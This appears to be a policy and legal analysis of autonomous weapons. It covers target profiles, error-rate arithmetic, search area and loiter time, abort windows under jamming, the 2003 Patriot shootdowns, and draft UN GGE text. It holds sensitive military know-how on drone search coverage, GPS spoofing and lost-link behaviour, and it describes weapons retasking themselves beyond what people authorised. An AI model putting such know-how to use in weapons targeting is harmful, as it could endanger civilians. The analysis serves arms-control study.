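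One proposed remedy is to add exceptions to the profile, for example by instructing the weapon to attack vehicles of a certain shape unless a red cross is visible nearby. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that everything is protected unless it is shown to be military. The software would protect only what it has learned to recognise, so civilians would have to make themselves recognisable. Fighters might also misuse the protective emblems once they learned that displaying one stops certain weapons.

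### Why the ICRC would rule out people as targets

The ICRC asks for an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a person's status is even harder to determine in advance than a lorry's. For example, a sensor would register the same movements from a civilian stealing weapons from an army base for personal gain as from one stealing them to help the enemy, but only the second can lose legal protection while the theft lasts.

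Soldiers pose a similar problem because they become protected once they surrender or can no longer defend themselves. States disagree on what counts as surrender. Some read a white flag as surrender, and others as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle and one about to raise it to fire may look much alike to a sensor. The ICRC warns that using large numbers of weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury could amount, in some circumstances, to the ancient crime of giving no quarter, in which an attacker leaves no survivors. The ICRC can also point to the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, the clearest evidence that governments can regulate a weapon by the kind of target that triggers it.

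Restricting autonomous weapons that target people to places without civilians, such as a fortified strip between two armies, may not make them lawful, because wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be there. Article 36 grants that the restriction might satisfy the rule on distinguishing soldiers from civilians, though it notes that states have not explicitly agreed on this. No choice of location removes the danger to the wounded and surrendering, so that danger deserves more weight than the point about civilians.

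There is also a moral objection that doesn't depend on error rates. Article 36 argues that a weapon designed to target people reduces them to data points before killing them, and that this is wrong even when they are combatants. The objection does not apply to a missile that recognises tanks, even though the crew may die. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) adds that a ban on targeting people would not be enough, because other autonomous weapons raise urgent concerns.

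Both limits would go further than existing law, which lets soldiers attack enemy fighters and lorries carrying shells. Governments that resist them have mostly objected to binding rules altogether, as the United States and Russia do, or tried to narrow which weapons the rules would cover. Germany once proposed a definition covering only systems that act without "pre-defined goals", and some states separate "automatic" weapons, which they consider predictable, from "autonomous" ones. Under either approach, a weapon that fires at any person could escape the rules if someone had set its target profile beforehand. Predictability matters, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on breadth, because the 10 kg mine is predictable and still strikes almost anyone who steps on it.

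States had still not agreed on specific prohibitions by late November 2026, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The UN human rights office has warned that, without a ban, weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals.

### How the surroundings change the class

Suppose a weapon's software detects 90% of the tanks it passes and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles. The share of its picks that are tanks is

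(0.90 × tanks) ÷ (0.90 × tanks + 0.02 × civilian vehicles).

The table applies this to several places, and then changes the software.

| Vehicles present | Software | Tanks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of picks that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks, 90 civilian | Flags 90% of tanks, 2% of civilian vehicles | 9 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 1 tank, 199 civilian | The same | 0.9 | 4.0 | 18% |
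| 1 tank, 199 civilian | Ten times fewer false flags (0.2%) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 69% |
| 10 tanks, 90 civilian | Flags 90% of all vehicles | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| 10 tanks, no civilian | Flags 90% of all vehicles | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The first two rows use identical software, but in the second most of the objects it picks are civilian, because 2% of the many civilian vehicles is more than 90% of one tank. At these error rates, the software picks more civilian vehicles than tanks once there are more than 45 civilian vehicles for each tank. Even if it were ten times better at ignoring civilian vehicles, its results on the busy road would still be worse than the original software's results among the ten tanks. In the last row, a very crude profile harms no civilian vehicles because there are none.

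Class breadth therefore depends on where people use the weapon as well as on its software, so an analyst can't judge it from the target profile alone. A larger area or a longer search also matters, because more vehicles pass the sensor. The arithmetic assumes that errors are random, which is optimistic, because software that mistakes one model of harvester for a tank may flag every one in the district.

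Even 83% may not meet the legal standard. The weapon in the first row would flag about two civilian vehicles, and a crew that knew the error rate could reasonably expect this. On the ICRC's account, that expectation makes the attack indiscriminate. The ICRC gives no numerical threshold, so it is unclear how rare false matches must be before a crew need not expect one.

### Tests of recognition under changed conditions

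Error rates also change from place to place. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They then tested it on 303 real pictures of seven of those types under branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for both naming a vehicle correctly and drawing a box accurately around it, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

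The pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles generally remained visible, and the detector struggled mainly to tell similar types apart. This matters most for narrow classes. A weapon looking for "armoured vehicles" is little affected if it confuses two tanks, but one looking for the Russian T-90 could strike a friendly Leopard 2. When the researchers added computer-generated camouflage to a quarter of the training mix, the score recovered to 69.9. Crude black bars drawn across the vehicles raised it to 62.6, so part of the original weakness came from training without half-hidden vehicles. The test set was small, and the researchers tried only one detector. They also tested it only on military vehicles, so the scores don't show how often it would flag a civilian lorry.

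Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to name 40 models of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes by day or night. The training images showed the vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. The network named 96.8% correctly in fresh images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes, where guessing would give 2.5%. When Shaya repeated the experiment with everything except the vehicle blanked out, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, which shows that the background had been misleading the network.

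Military images can have the same flaw. On a long-established set of images of ten types of military vehicle, a network trained and tested with the vehicles blanked out still identified 73.3% of them, against 10% by chance, because it could use the ground around each vehicle. A developer who relied on that benchmark's usual score of about 99% could believe that the software recognised the vehicles themselves when it was partly recognising the background.

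Shaya also tested a network that had training images of most vehicles at a given viewing angle but lacked them for a few. It correctly named only 9.0% of the missing ones and mistook most of the others for vehicles it had been trained on at that angle. If a weapon's developers had many pictures of enemy tanks from above and few of local farm machinery, similar errors would tend to label farm machinery as tanks. This is an inference from civilian vehicles in a preprint by one researcher. The network also had to choose a vehicle for every image, whereas a weapon's software could have the option of finding none.

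Wider classes can also be hard to detect. Liezenga and colleagues tested their merged "vehicle" and "person" classes on 3,316 frames of new military footage, some with snow or with targets partly hidden by trees. The best public detector only approached an average precision of 30%. None of the public detectors had trained on that footage, and the researchers concluded that training on military images remains crucial.

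None of these three tests used decoys or measured the two error rates in the tank example. If camouflage cut detection from 90% to 60%, and unfamiliar ground raised false flags from 2% to 6%, the share of the weapon's picks that were tanks would fall from 83% to 53% among the ten tanks, and from 18% to 5% on the busy road. These changes are hypothetical, but they are modest compared with the drop Shaya found between landscapes. A crew would need error rates measured on similar ground, with local civilian vehicles included, to know what its weapon is likely to strike.

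## How far, how long and how many times a weapon may search and strike

Three limits determine how many objects a weapon can meet and attack after its user last checked the scene. The geographic box is the area the weapon may not or cannot leave, loiter time is how long it can keep searching before it strikes, returns or destroys itself, and the number of engagements is how many times it can strike. The number of civilian vehicles a weapon will pass depends on the box and the loiter time, so a crew cannot predict it just from knowing how often the weapon mistakes such a vehicle for a tank. The number of engagements then limits the harm those encounters can do.

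### How much ground a weapon covers

A drone that flies along with its camera pointing down searches a strip of ground:

area searched = sensor width × speed × time

Sensor width is the width of the strip in which the software can recognise a target, which may be narrower than the sensor's full image. With a width of 1 km and a speed of 100 km/h, a drone covers 10 square km in six minutes and 200 square km in two hours. If the crew confines it to a box, it cannot cover more ground than the box contains, however long it flies.

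Suppose the countryside holds an average of one civilian look-alike per 50 square km, where a look-alike is a civilian object that the software would accept as a target. The drone can expect to meet 0.2 of them in six minutes and 4 in two hours. If the look-alikes are scattered at random, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number and e is about 2.718. That gives 18% for the short search and 98% for the long one. Confining the two-hour search to a box of 25 square km, which holds half a look-alike on average, cuts the chance to 39%.

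Real look-alikes cluster, which lowers a drone's chance of meeting any but not the average number it meets. If they always stand in groups of four, as they might on large farms, a drone searching for two hours without a box still meets four on average, but its chance of meeting any falls from 98% to 63%. A crew that looked only at that chance would think the clustered countryside safer, although a weapon able to strike repeatedly could do as much harm there.

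### One strike or many

Many loitering munitions destroy themselves in the attack, so each can strike only once, and its search ends at the first object that matches the target profile. Suppose the same countryside also holds 0.08 tanks per square km, and the software recognises all of them. One match in five is then a look-alike, so a single-use munition has at most a 20% chance of striking a look-alike, however long it searches.

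| Search | Ground covered | Look-alikes expected | Chance of meeting at least one | Chance that a single-use drone strikes one, with tanks present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes, no box | 10 square km | 0.2 | 18% | 13% |
| 2 hours, no box | 200 square km | 4 | 98% | 20% |
| 2 hours, 25 square km box | 25 square km | 0.5 | 39% | 18% |

The last column assumes that the tanks are still there. If they have left, nothing ends the search early, and the chance of striking a look-alike equals the chance of meeting one. The chance that the two-hour search without a box hits something civilian then rises from 20% to 98%, with the same software and settings. Long searches are therefore most dangerous when the crew's information about the enemy is wrong. A time limit protects civilians mainly in that case, because it stops a drone that should have found its target already.

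A weapon that can strike more than once can keep making mistakes after its first. A drone with four bombs, sent on the same two-hour search after the tanks had gone, would hit about three look-alikes on average. Twenty single-use drones searching separate ground would hit nearly twenty in total. If all twenty searched only the 25 square km box, it would contain just half a look-alike on average, though several drones might strike the same one.

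An explosion brings out rescuers and sends drivers onto other roads, so by the second strike the scene may no longer resemble the one the crew assessed. Limiting the weapon to one engagement, followed by a report to the crew, gives people a chance to reassess the scene before another strike.

### Traffic through the box

A box limits the number of encounters only if nothing drives into it. The drone in the example covers all 25 square km in 15 minutes, then flies over the same ground for another hour and 45 minutes. If the look-alikes are parked, the later passes mainly give the software more chances to misread the same objects. But if one look-alike an hour drives into the box and the drone sees each of them, the expected number over two hours rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the chance of meeting at least one rises from 39% to 92%. The drone would miss some, since a car at 60 km/h crosses a 5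 km box in five minutes. Even if it saw only a third of them, the chance of meeting at least one look-alike would be 69%.

A small search area over a motorway junction does little to limit what a weapon can strike unless the time limit is also short, because new vehicles keep arriving. Over a field with no track through it, the small area is nearly enough on its own.

If a reconnaissance drone has just surveyed the box and found no look-alikes, the danger comes only from those that arrive later, so it grows with time since the survey, not time since launch. If one look-alike arrives per hour on average, the chance that at least one has entered is 15% after ten minutes and 86% after two hours. That chance passes 50% after 42 minutes, compared with 42 seconds on a road that brings one a minute and nearly 17 hours on a track that brings one a day.

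Planning and flying to the box take up some of this time. The drone in the example takes an hour to fly to a box 100 km away. With one arrival an hour, a survey made just before launch would probably be out of date before the search began, unless someone kept watching the box.

### How a weapon stays inside its box

Most long-range drones and missiles find their position from satellite navigation signals such as GPS. To set a box, the crew typically draws a shape on a map, and the weapon's computer repeatedly checks whether the weapon is inside it. If the weapon strays outside, the computer turns it back or blocks an attack. If the computer checks only the weapon's position, a drone at the edge of its box may still be able to strike a vehicle it detects a kilometre outside. To prevent this, the computer must also estimate the target's position and check that it is inside the box.

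Jamming drowns out satellite signals. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the computer may calculate a position inside the box when the weapon is far outside it. A drone that detects the loss of signal can estimate its position from its heading, airspeed and elapsed time, but wind makes the estimate less accurate. In 15 minutes, a 20 km/h crosswind that the drone cannot measure would push it 5 km off course, the full width of the box. Better motion sensors slow this drift but cost more.

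The main alternative is visual navigation, in which the computer matches the ground below against stored satellite pictures or maps. Radio jamming doesn't affect it, but it works poorly over water, snow or featureless fields, in darkness or low cloud, and where shelling has made the pictures or maps out of date.

What the weapon does after losing track of its position therefore matters more than how accurately it navigates in good conditions. Its designers may have programmed it to fly back, land or destroy itself. If it keeps searching, the box no longer limits where it can strike, and only its fuel or battery does. An analyst who wants to know a weapon's box should ask how it behaves under jamming, particularly in a war where both sides jam satellite signals along the front.

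Fuel limits where a weapon can go whatever happens to the signals, but only very loosely. A drone that can fly for two hours at 100 km/h can reach anything within 200 km, a circle of about 126,000 square km. It can search only 200 square km of that, but if its navigation fails, nobody can be sure which part it will search.

### Declared, software and physical limits

A declared limit is set out in an order, a manual or a public statement, and works only if people obey it. A software limit is a setting that the weapon's computer applies. Once set, it works without anyone having to obey it, as long as the crew entered it correctly and the sensors supply the right position and time. A physical limit comes from how the weapon is built, such as the size of its battery. The same restriction can take any of the three forms.

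| | Declared | Software | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | An order to attack only east of the river | A shape on a map that the computer checks | Range on one tank of fuel, or a mooring cable |
| Time | An order to stop at dawn | A timer that ends the search | Battery life |
| Number of engagements | An order to launch two drones | A counter that disarms the weapon after two strikes | One warhead |

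Physical limits are the hardest to evade, and outsiders can measure them on a captured weapon. They are also usually the loosest, because designers want one battery to serve many missions. If a drone can fly for two hours but its crew is said to restrict it to ten minutes, that restriction depends on software or orders. Captured software may show whether a timer exists, perhaps what value the crew chose, and whether soldiers can change that value in the field. If they can, the timer protects civilians from the drone's mistakes but does little to stop a crew from choosing a longer search.

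An analyst who finds only a declared limit should also record the software or physical limit. Noting that a weapon is limited to ten minutes by its orders and two hours by its battery is more useful than giving either figure alone. A weapon that can move its own boundary during flight has no firm software limit, and this ability should be classified under retasking.

### Why an assessment goes out of date

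The legal case for limiting how long and over what area an autonomous weapon operates rests on the judgement its user has to make in advance. In SIPRI's 2021 study, Boulanin and colleagues explain that because the surroundings partly trigger the strike, the user can decide to apply force further ahead than with traditional weapons, based on assumptions about conditions at the time of the strike. The longer the gap, the more the decision depends on those assumptions, and if they prove wrong, the user has approved an attack for circumstances that never arose.

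The study examines how long before an attack, and how far from it, a person may make the evaluations that humanitarian law requires. It finds no general answer in the law on how closely people must be involved. States read the law in two ways. On one reading, the law is concerned only with effects, so an assessment may be any age provided that the expected results stay lawful. A six-hour search for a warship in an empty sea would raise no difficulty. On the other, the law also requires people to make the judgements themselves, so the six hours matter even if the weapon hits the right ship, because nobody judged the attack in the circumstances in which it took place.

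Both readings rule out some long searches. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that it would be unlawful to use a weapon whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. A user who cannot estimate what will enter a box over several hours has trouble showing that the effects are limited.

Commanders have always acted on old information, but the danger is wider when a weapon has to search for its target. Planners may choose a bridge days before a missile hits it without making the missile open-ended, because they know which bridge it will hit and can study the bridge and the houses around it. If the surroundings change, the danger stays near that bridge. When a searching weapon's information goes out of date, the change can alter which object it strikes and where, so its user has to worry about new arrivals anywhere in the search area.

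A better defence is that the weapon's camera sees the vehicle seconds before impact, while the commander's information may be hours old. This defence is strong for a target such as a radar, because a current sensor reading can settle most of what matters. It is much weaker for a requisitioned lorry, because the camera may not show how the lorry is now being used. How long a commander's assessment stays valid therefore depends partly on the target class.

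Distance adds to the problem because it lengthens the flight and usually means that the crew knows less about the place. Soldiers dug in beside a bridge for a month may know that a school bus crosses at three o'clock. A crew 150 km away has to learn this from pictures, and a picture taken at noon won't show the bus.

These differences make a single legal time limit hard to justify. Ten minutes may be too long at a road junction and needlessly short at sea. UNODA reports that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran four workshops during the August talks in which delegates could work through scenarios in different settings. Instead of setting a fixed time, a rule could require a new look at the scene whenever the expected number of arrivals passes some threshold, but armies would have to estimate traffic in places they don't control, and they could underestimate it to suit themselves.

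### The limits in the American directive and the UN text

Directive 3000.09 limits time and area partly through design requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match what its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe, and the 2023 version added the area.

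The clause governs "engagements", which may not include searches. A drone may loiter for four hours and attack in ten seconds. If only those ten seconds count as the engagement, the clause barely restricts the search. The clause's reference to what commanders intend supports a wider reading, since a commander who wants a result by noon also wants the search to finish by then. The clause doesn't mention a limit on the number of engagements, but the other operational constraints it mentions could include one.

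Under the December 2025 draft text of the UN's GGE on LAWS, states "should" ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting the scale of the operation. Scale covers the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapons can undertake autonomously. A separate item would limit the weapons' operation to a defined perimeter.

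The wording does not specify whether the number applies to each weapon or to the whole attack. If it applies to each weapon, twenty single-use drones could strike twenty times under a limit of one strike. The phrase "scale of the operation" favours counting all twenty together. That is also the better rule, because otherwise an army could avoid the limit by buying more, simpler drones.

The text changed before governments adopted it in September 2026, and the evidence about these limits is indirect. The December draft listed five measures for keeping human control. In its working paper on the July draft, the ICRC refers to four and objects that negotiators had removed the restriction to military objectives. The December draft had put that restriction in the same item as the perimeter, so the separate perimeter requirement was probably removed too.

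On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. According to a United Nations transcript, he had split one of the measures in two, and he said that one paragraph was in essence in line with the expert group's 2023 report, with clarification to make it operational. That paragraph is most likely the one that limits duration and scope. Digital Watch summarises the 2023 report as saying that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The chair turned next to sub-paragraph (d), where he had changed a word describing how much something may change. A United Nations transcript from the final day shows Türkiye's delegate linking (d) to mission parameters, the subject that followed the limits on duration and scope in December.

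Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not list those limits among the losses, so they probably survived in some form. It is less certain that a limit on the number of engagements did, because Digital Watch's summary of the 2023 language does not include one. The exact wording is in the adopted report.

Two of the cuts that Human Rights Watch does list affect this dimension. One removed the reference to design and development, so an army could argue that an order limiting a search to one hour is enough and that the weapon needs no built-in timer. The other removed the provision on predictability and reliability, which the ICRC had asked delegates to keep alongside the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. In the ICRC's view, the two provisions together put the rule against indiscriminate attacks into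 practice.

Türkiye's reading of the measure on mission parameters expressly covers navigation, so the crew would set the boundary of the box and the weapon could choose its own route inside it. The choice of route makes little difference in a box of 25 square km, because the drone searches all of it. In a box of 2,500 square km, the route determines which 200 square km the drone searches, so to check the scene beforehand the crew would have to check the whole box.

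### Mines

A mine is difficult to place on this dimension because its speed is zero, so the search formula gives zero ground searched. Yet mines have killed people decades after the wars in which they were laid. People and vehicles come to the mine, so the expected number of encounters is the number that cross its trigger area each year multiplied by the years it stays active.

An anti-personnel mine doesn't move and can strike only once. Suppose that someone steps on any given mine once in a thousand years on average. A field of 1,000 such mines would still kill or injure about one person a year, and about 30 over three decades.

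A buried mine is among the most tightly bounded weapons in area, since its user knows within a pace where it will strike, though not when. The assessment that justified laying it can also expire unusually completely. Soldiers may have laid a minefield because they expected enemy infantry to cross it that week. After a ceasefire, no enemy is left to cross, and anyone who sets off a mine is someone the soldiers had no right to attack. An analyst should therefore make clear that a mine is open-ended in time, even though it is tightly bounded in area and number of engagements.

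Naval mines vary more in the area they cover. A moored mine that reacts to a ship's magnetic field or noise covers a circle of water around its cable, and in a shipping lane dozens of vessels can pass through that circle in a day. The American Cold War mine CAPTOR released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine, so it could strike as far away as the torpedo could travel. A mine's cable holds it in place, but a storm can break the cable, and the mine then drifts with no boundary.

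Governments began limiting how long mines may stay dangerous more than a century ago. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. The CCW's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, requires at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

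These rules show that states can agree on figures for how long a weapon may remain active. Under their mandate, the experts in the UN talks were to take the example of existing protocols into account, and A News reports that the group's next two years of work may end in a recommendation for a binding protocol. The 1907 rule also counts time from when human control ends, which is close to when a commander's assessment starts to go out of date.

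The figures themselves would not transfer to drones. A loose mine drifting on a 4 km/h current travels 4 km in its permitted hour and touches only what lies in its path. The drone in the example searches 100 square km in an hour, so a time limit for drones would also need to account for their speed and sensor width.

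## Whether people can abort or retask a weapon after launch

People set a weapon's search area, time limit and target profile before launch, using what they know at the time. If a bus then stops beside the target, those settings don't protect its passengers. Someone has to notice the bus while the weapon can still receive a command to abort or change target.

Control after launch can mean four different abilities. Watching means receiving pictures or position reports during the flight, from the weapon or from another sensor. Aborting means stopping an attack already under way. A person retasks a weapon by giving it a new target, area or task. For example, crews can send new targets by satellite to recent versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile in mid-flight. A weapon retasks itself when its software makes such a change without a person's approval.

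A weapon can have one of these abilities without the others. A laser-guided bomb usually sends back no picture, but the person aiming the laser can steer it into an empty field by moving the spot there. A drone pilot may still receive video after the drone has stopped receiving commands.

A weapon stays mission-bounded when a person monitors, aborts or retasks it, because any change of plan remains a human decision. Retasking still needs care, since a target chosen in mid-flight may get a minute's scrutiny instead of days, and an operator who doubles the search area makes the weapon more open-ended. But a person made that decision and can answer for it. When a weapon retasks itself, its limits change without anyone having judged whether they should.

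Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off or suspend an attack if it turns out that they have aimed at something other than a military objective, or that the civilian harm they should expect is excessive compared with the military advantage. This does not outlaw weapons that cannot be recalled, such as artillery shells, but the same article also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. If an army had two similar drones and its crews could abort only one of them after launch, it would struggle to justify using the other over a town.

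An automatic cut-off is different from a person's ability to intervene. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) lists fail-safes under controls on the weapon and supervision under controls on human–machine interaction. A fail-safe works even when nobody is paying attention, but it responds only to conditions its designers foresaw. A person can respond to something unforeseen if there is enough time.

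### How long the abort window lasts

For a weapon that has locked onto a target, the time available is

abort window = the shorter of (time the link survives after lock-on) and (time to impact) − human delay.

Human delay is the time a person needs to notice a problem, decide and send the command. A drone that locks on at 1,000 m and closes at 40 m/s hits its target after 25 seconds. If it loses its link 600 m from the target, the operator can reach it only for the first 10 seconds. An operator who needs 8 seconds can therefore abort or retask it only if the problem appears within 2 seconds of lock-on.

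The operator can therefore act only on problems that become visible in the first two seconds after lock-on. In the remaining 23 seconds, a pedestrian can walk about 35 m and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 320 m, so a street that was empty at lock-on may be occupied at impact.

| Change to the example | Link lasts | Time to impact | Human delay | Abort window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 s | 25 s | 8 s | 2 s |
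| Drone closes at 60 m/s | 6.7 s | 16.7 s | 8 s | None |
| Operator needs 12 seconds | 10 s | 25 s | 12 s | None |
| Link survives to 200 m | 20 s | 25 s | 8 s | 12 s |
| Link survives to impact | 25 s | 25 s | 8 s | 17 s |
| Drone locks on at 2,000 m | 35 s | 50 s | 8 s | 27 s |

The apparent improvement in the last row makes the operator more likely to lock onto the wrong thing, because at twice the distance a truck fills a quarter as much of the picture. A better camera or a slower approach would help, although the slower approach gives defenders longer to shoot the drone down.

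The formula slightly overestimates the abort window for a weapon whose link survives to the end, because a drone also needs time to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², moving 20 m off its course takes 2 seconds, which shortens the 17-second window to 15. The drone also needs a safe place to go. Over a city, turning away from one street may send a live warhead into the next, unless the abort command also disarms it.

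For a weapon that finds its own targets, the operator's window to intervene starts when the operator learns what the weapon has found. Designers can lengthen this window by making the weapon report each match and circle for a fixed time before it dives. If it circles for 30 seconds with a working link, an operator with an 8-second delay has 22 seconds to intervene before the dive begins. Without that pause, the operator may first learn of the target during the dive.

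### What weapons do when the link fails

Radio links often fail close to the target, even without jamming, because a diving drone drops behind buildings and hills that block its signal. Jamming makes this worse because radio power falls with the square of distance. If the pilot's transmitter is 8 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 m from it, the jamming arrives 256 times stronger than the command. Techniques such as rapidly switching frequency offset some of that disadvantage. A jammer beside the target may hardly disturb the video, which is received near the pilot, so the pilot can still be watching the attack after losing the ability to stop it.

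Designers have to decide beforehand what the weapon does next. The consequences depend on whether a person has already chosen the target.

| Response to a lost link | If the weapon is still searching | If a person has locked it onto a target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | It may find and strike an object nobody can protect | It strikes the chosen object, whatever has happened around it | Nobody can correct a mistake |
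| Return | It flies home | It breaks off the attack | Any jammer can defeat it, and its route may reveal the crew's position |
| Loiter | It circles until the link recovers | It breaks off and waits for a new lock | It uses up its battery while exposed to fire |
| Self-destruct or ditch | The search ends | The attack ends | The army loses the weapon, which may come down on something else |

Loitering only postpones the choice, because a weapon that never regains its link must eventually do something else.

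Jamming gives designers a reason to let drones continue after losing contact with their operators. If an enemy can cut the link on eight flights in ten, a drone that always turns back fails on those eight. Terminal guidance recovers many of these attacks by letting the drone finish a strike that a person began. An army whose drones lose contact before anyone has found a target faces the same pressure to let them search by themselves. Doing so changes the weapon from homing to class attack, although a manual might describe both simply as the drone continuing its mission.

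The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. They could still finish an attack on a target the operator had selected. The rule did not limit how much the scene could change after that selection.

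One answer is to limit blind time, the period between the last moment a person could have stopped the weapon and the impact. In the worked example, blind time is 15 seconds. A designer could let the drone continue only if it loses its link in the last 5 seconds before impact, which is 200 m at the drone's speed in the example, and make it climb away if it loses the link earlier. This rule would have stopped the attack in the example, which is why armies that face heavy jamming would resist it.

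They can also protect the link itself. Some drones unspool a thin optical fibre that radio jamming cannot affect, though the fibre limits their range and can snag or break. A second drone can relay the signal from above. Crews also have reasons to do without a link, because a transmitter can give away their position and an enemy who learned to forge the abort command could disarm their weapons. Encryption makes forgery much harder but does not hide the transmitter.

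### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People may not intervene even when they have time to. Official inquiries into the two losses that Sharkey cites against short veto times describe how people came to accept a computer's mistake.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 findings, the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars like the battery's own. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

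The crew had about one minute to decide. Even with an 8-second delay, they had about 50 seconds, far more than the drone operator in the worked example has. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats instead of spotting false alarms. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, but criteria based only on those Iraq possessed would have been safer. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew saw less of the surrounding airspace than they should have.

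On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the operators had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

In a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the system's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units in 30 days. The system therefore had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

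These inquiries are good evidence that a right to intervene can go unused, but they do not isolate the reason. The Tornado probably had an equipment fault, the crew lacked information, and the classification rules were too broad. Intervening was also dangerous, because a crew that held its fire against a real anti-radiation missile could have lost its radar and perhaps been killed. An operator watching a drone approach a lorry usually risks only the drone, so that operator may be more willing to abort than the Patriot cases suggest.

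An analyst should treat an abort button as an upper limit on human control. Exercise records showing that crews stopped attacks after planted false alarms would be stronger evidence of that control than a manual that lists the button.

### What the UN text asks for

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contains two measures on control after launch. Under one, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters unless a person intervenes. This expressly covers changes that come from machine learning during use.

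Under the other, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The last three terms come from the law on mines. In the CCW's amended mines protocol, self-destruction destroys the munition, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation makes it inoperable by exhausting an essential part such as a battery.

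Because the draft says "and/or", a drone with no link whose battery dies after two hours would appear to satisfy the second measure, although nobody could stop it during those two hours. The measure works well for weapons left behind after a battle, but it doesn't guarantee that people can abort an attack. The word "timely" is also vague. Switching off a minefield within a day of a ceasefire might be timely, but a command to a diving drone may have to arrive within two seconds to be useful. Other provisions in the draft call for human judgement and control suited to the context, which could require a way to abort in some operations, but none of the listed measures requires one.

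The first measure also drew criticism in January 2026, when the group's chair consulted observers, including campaign groups and states outside the treaty. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported unease about the word "significantly" and the language on machine learning. Some participants also wanted the text to say that updates to AI systems must lead to new training and technical support. The December draft did ask for a legal check of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. That check covers software retraining by engineers between missions, while the measure on mission parameters covers changes during a mission.

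The chair presented his revised draft on 3 September and said that sub-paragraph (d), most likely the one on mission parameters, now used "material" because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous (see United Nations). "Material" is clearer only if states agree on what it means. Lawyers often call a fact material if it could change a reasonable person's decision. Under that definition, a weapon would not be allowed to make a change that might have led its commander to refuse the launch.

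The deactivation measure was probably still in the draft at that stage. The ICRC's paper on the July version suggests that only the perimeter item had been dropped from the December list, and the chair mentioned no other deletions. This doesn't show what delegates did with the measure on the last night. Any wording they adopted is in the final report, so the December text can't be treated as agreed.

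Türkiye's statement about autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised concerned paragraph 36(d). According to a United Nations transcript, these functions included those "for self-protection and navigation". The chair agreed to record the statement and no other delegation spoke about it, so it remains one state's reading. Türkiye also listed several paragraphs in which it read "must" as reflecting only existing obligations. The list was not exhaustive and did not include paragraph 36. That paragraph's December counterpart said only that states "should" take these measures.

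### Where rerouting ends and self-retasking begins

Türkiye's distinction is sensible for navigation, because a drone that flies round a hill to reach the same bridge has not changed its mission. A useful test is whether a change makes possible a strike that nobody had authorised. If it does, the weapon has retasked itself.

| What the weapon does | What a person authorised | Result |
|---|---|---|
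| Flies round an air-defence gun to the same target | The target, with a free choice of route | Rerouting |
| Finds its bridge destroyed and attacks the next on a list | Both bridges, in that order | A planned alternative |
| Follows a tank out of its box | Tanks inside the box | Self-retasking |
| Searches for another 20 minutes | One hour | Self-retasking |
| Fires on a gun that is shooting at it | Tanks only | Self-retasking |

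A preplanned alternative target keeps the weapon bounded only if the crew assessed both targets. If they studied one bridge for a week and added a second from an old map, the weapon would still be following its programming when it attacked the second bridge, but that attack would be based on little human judgement.

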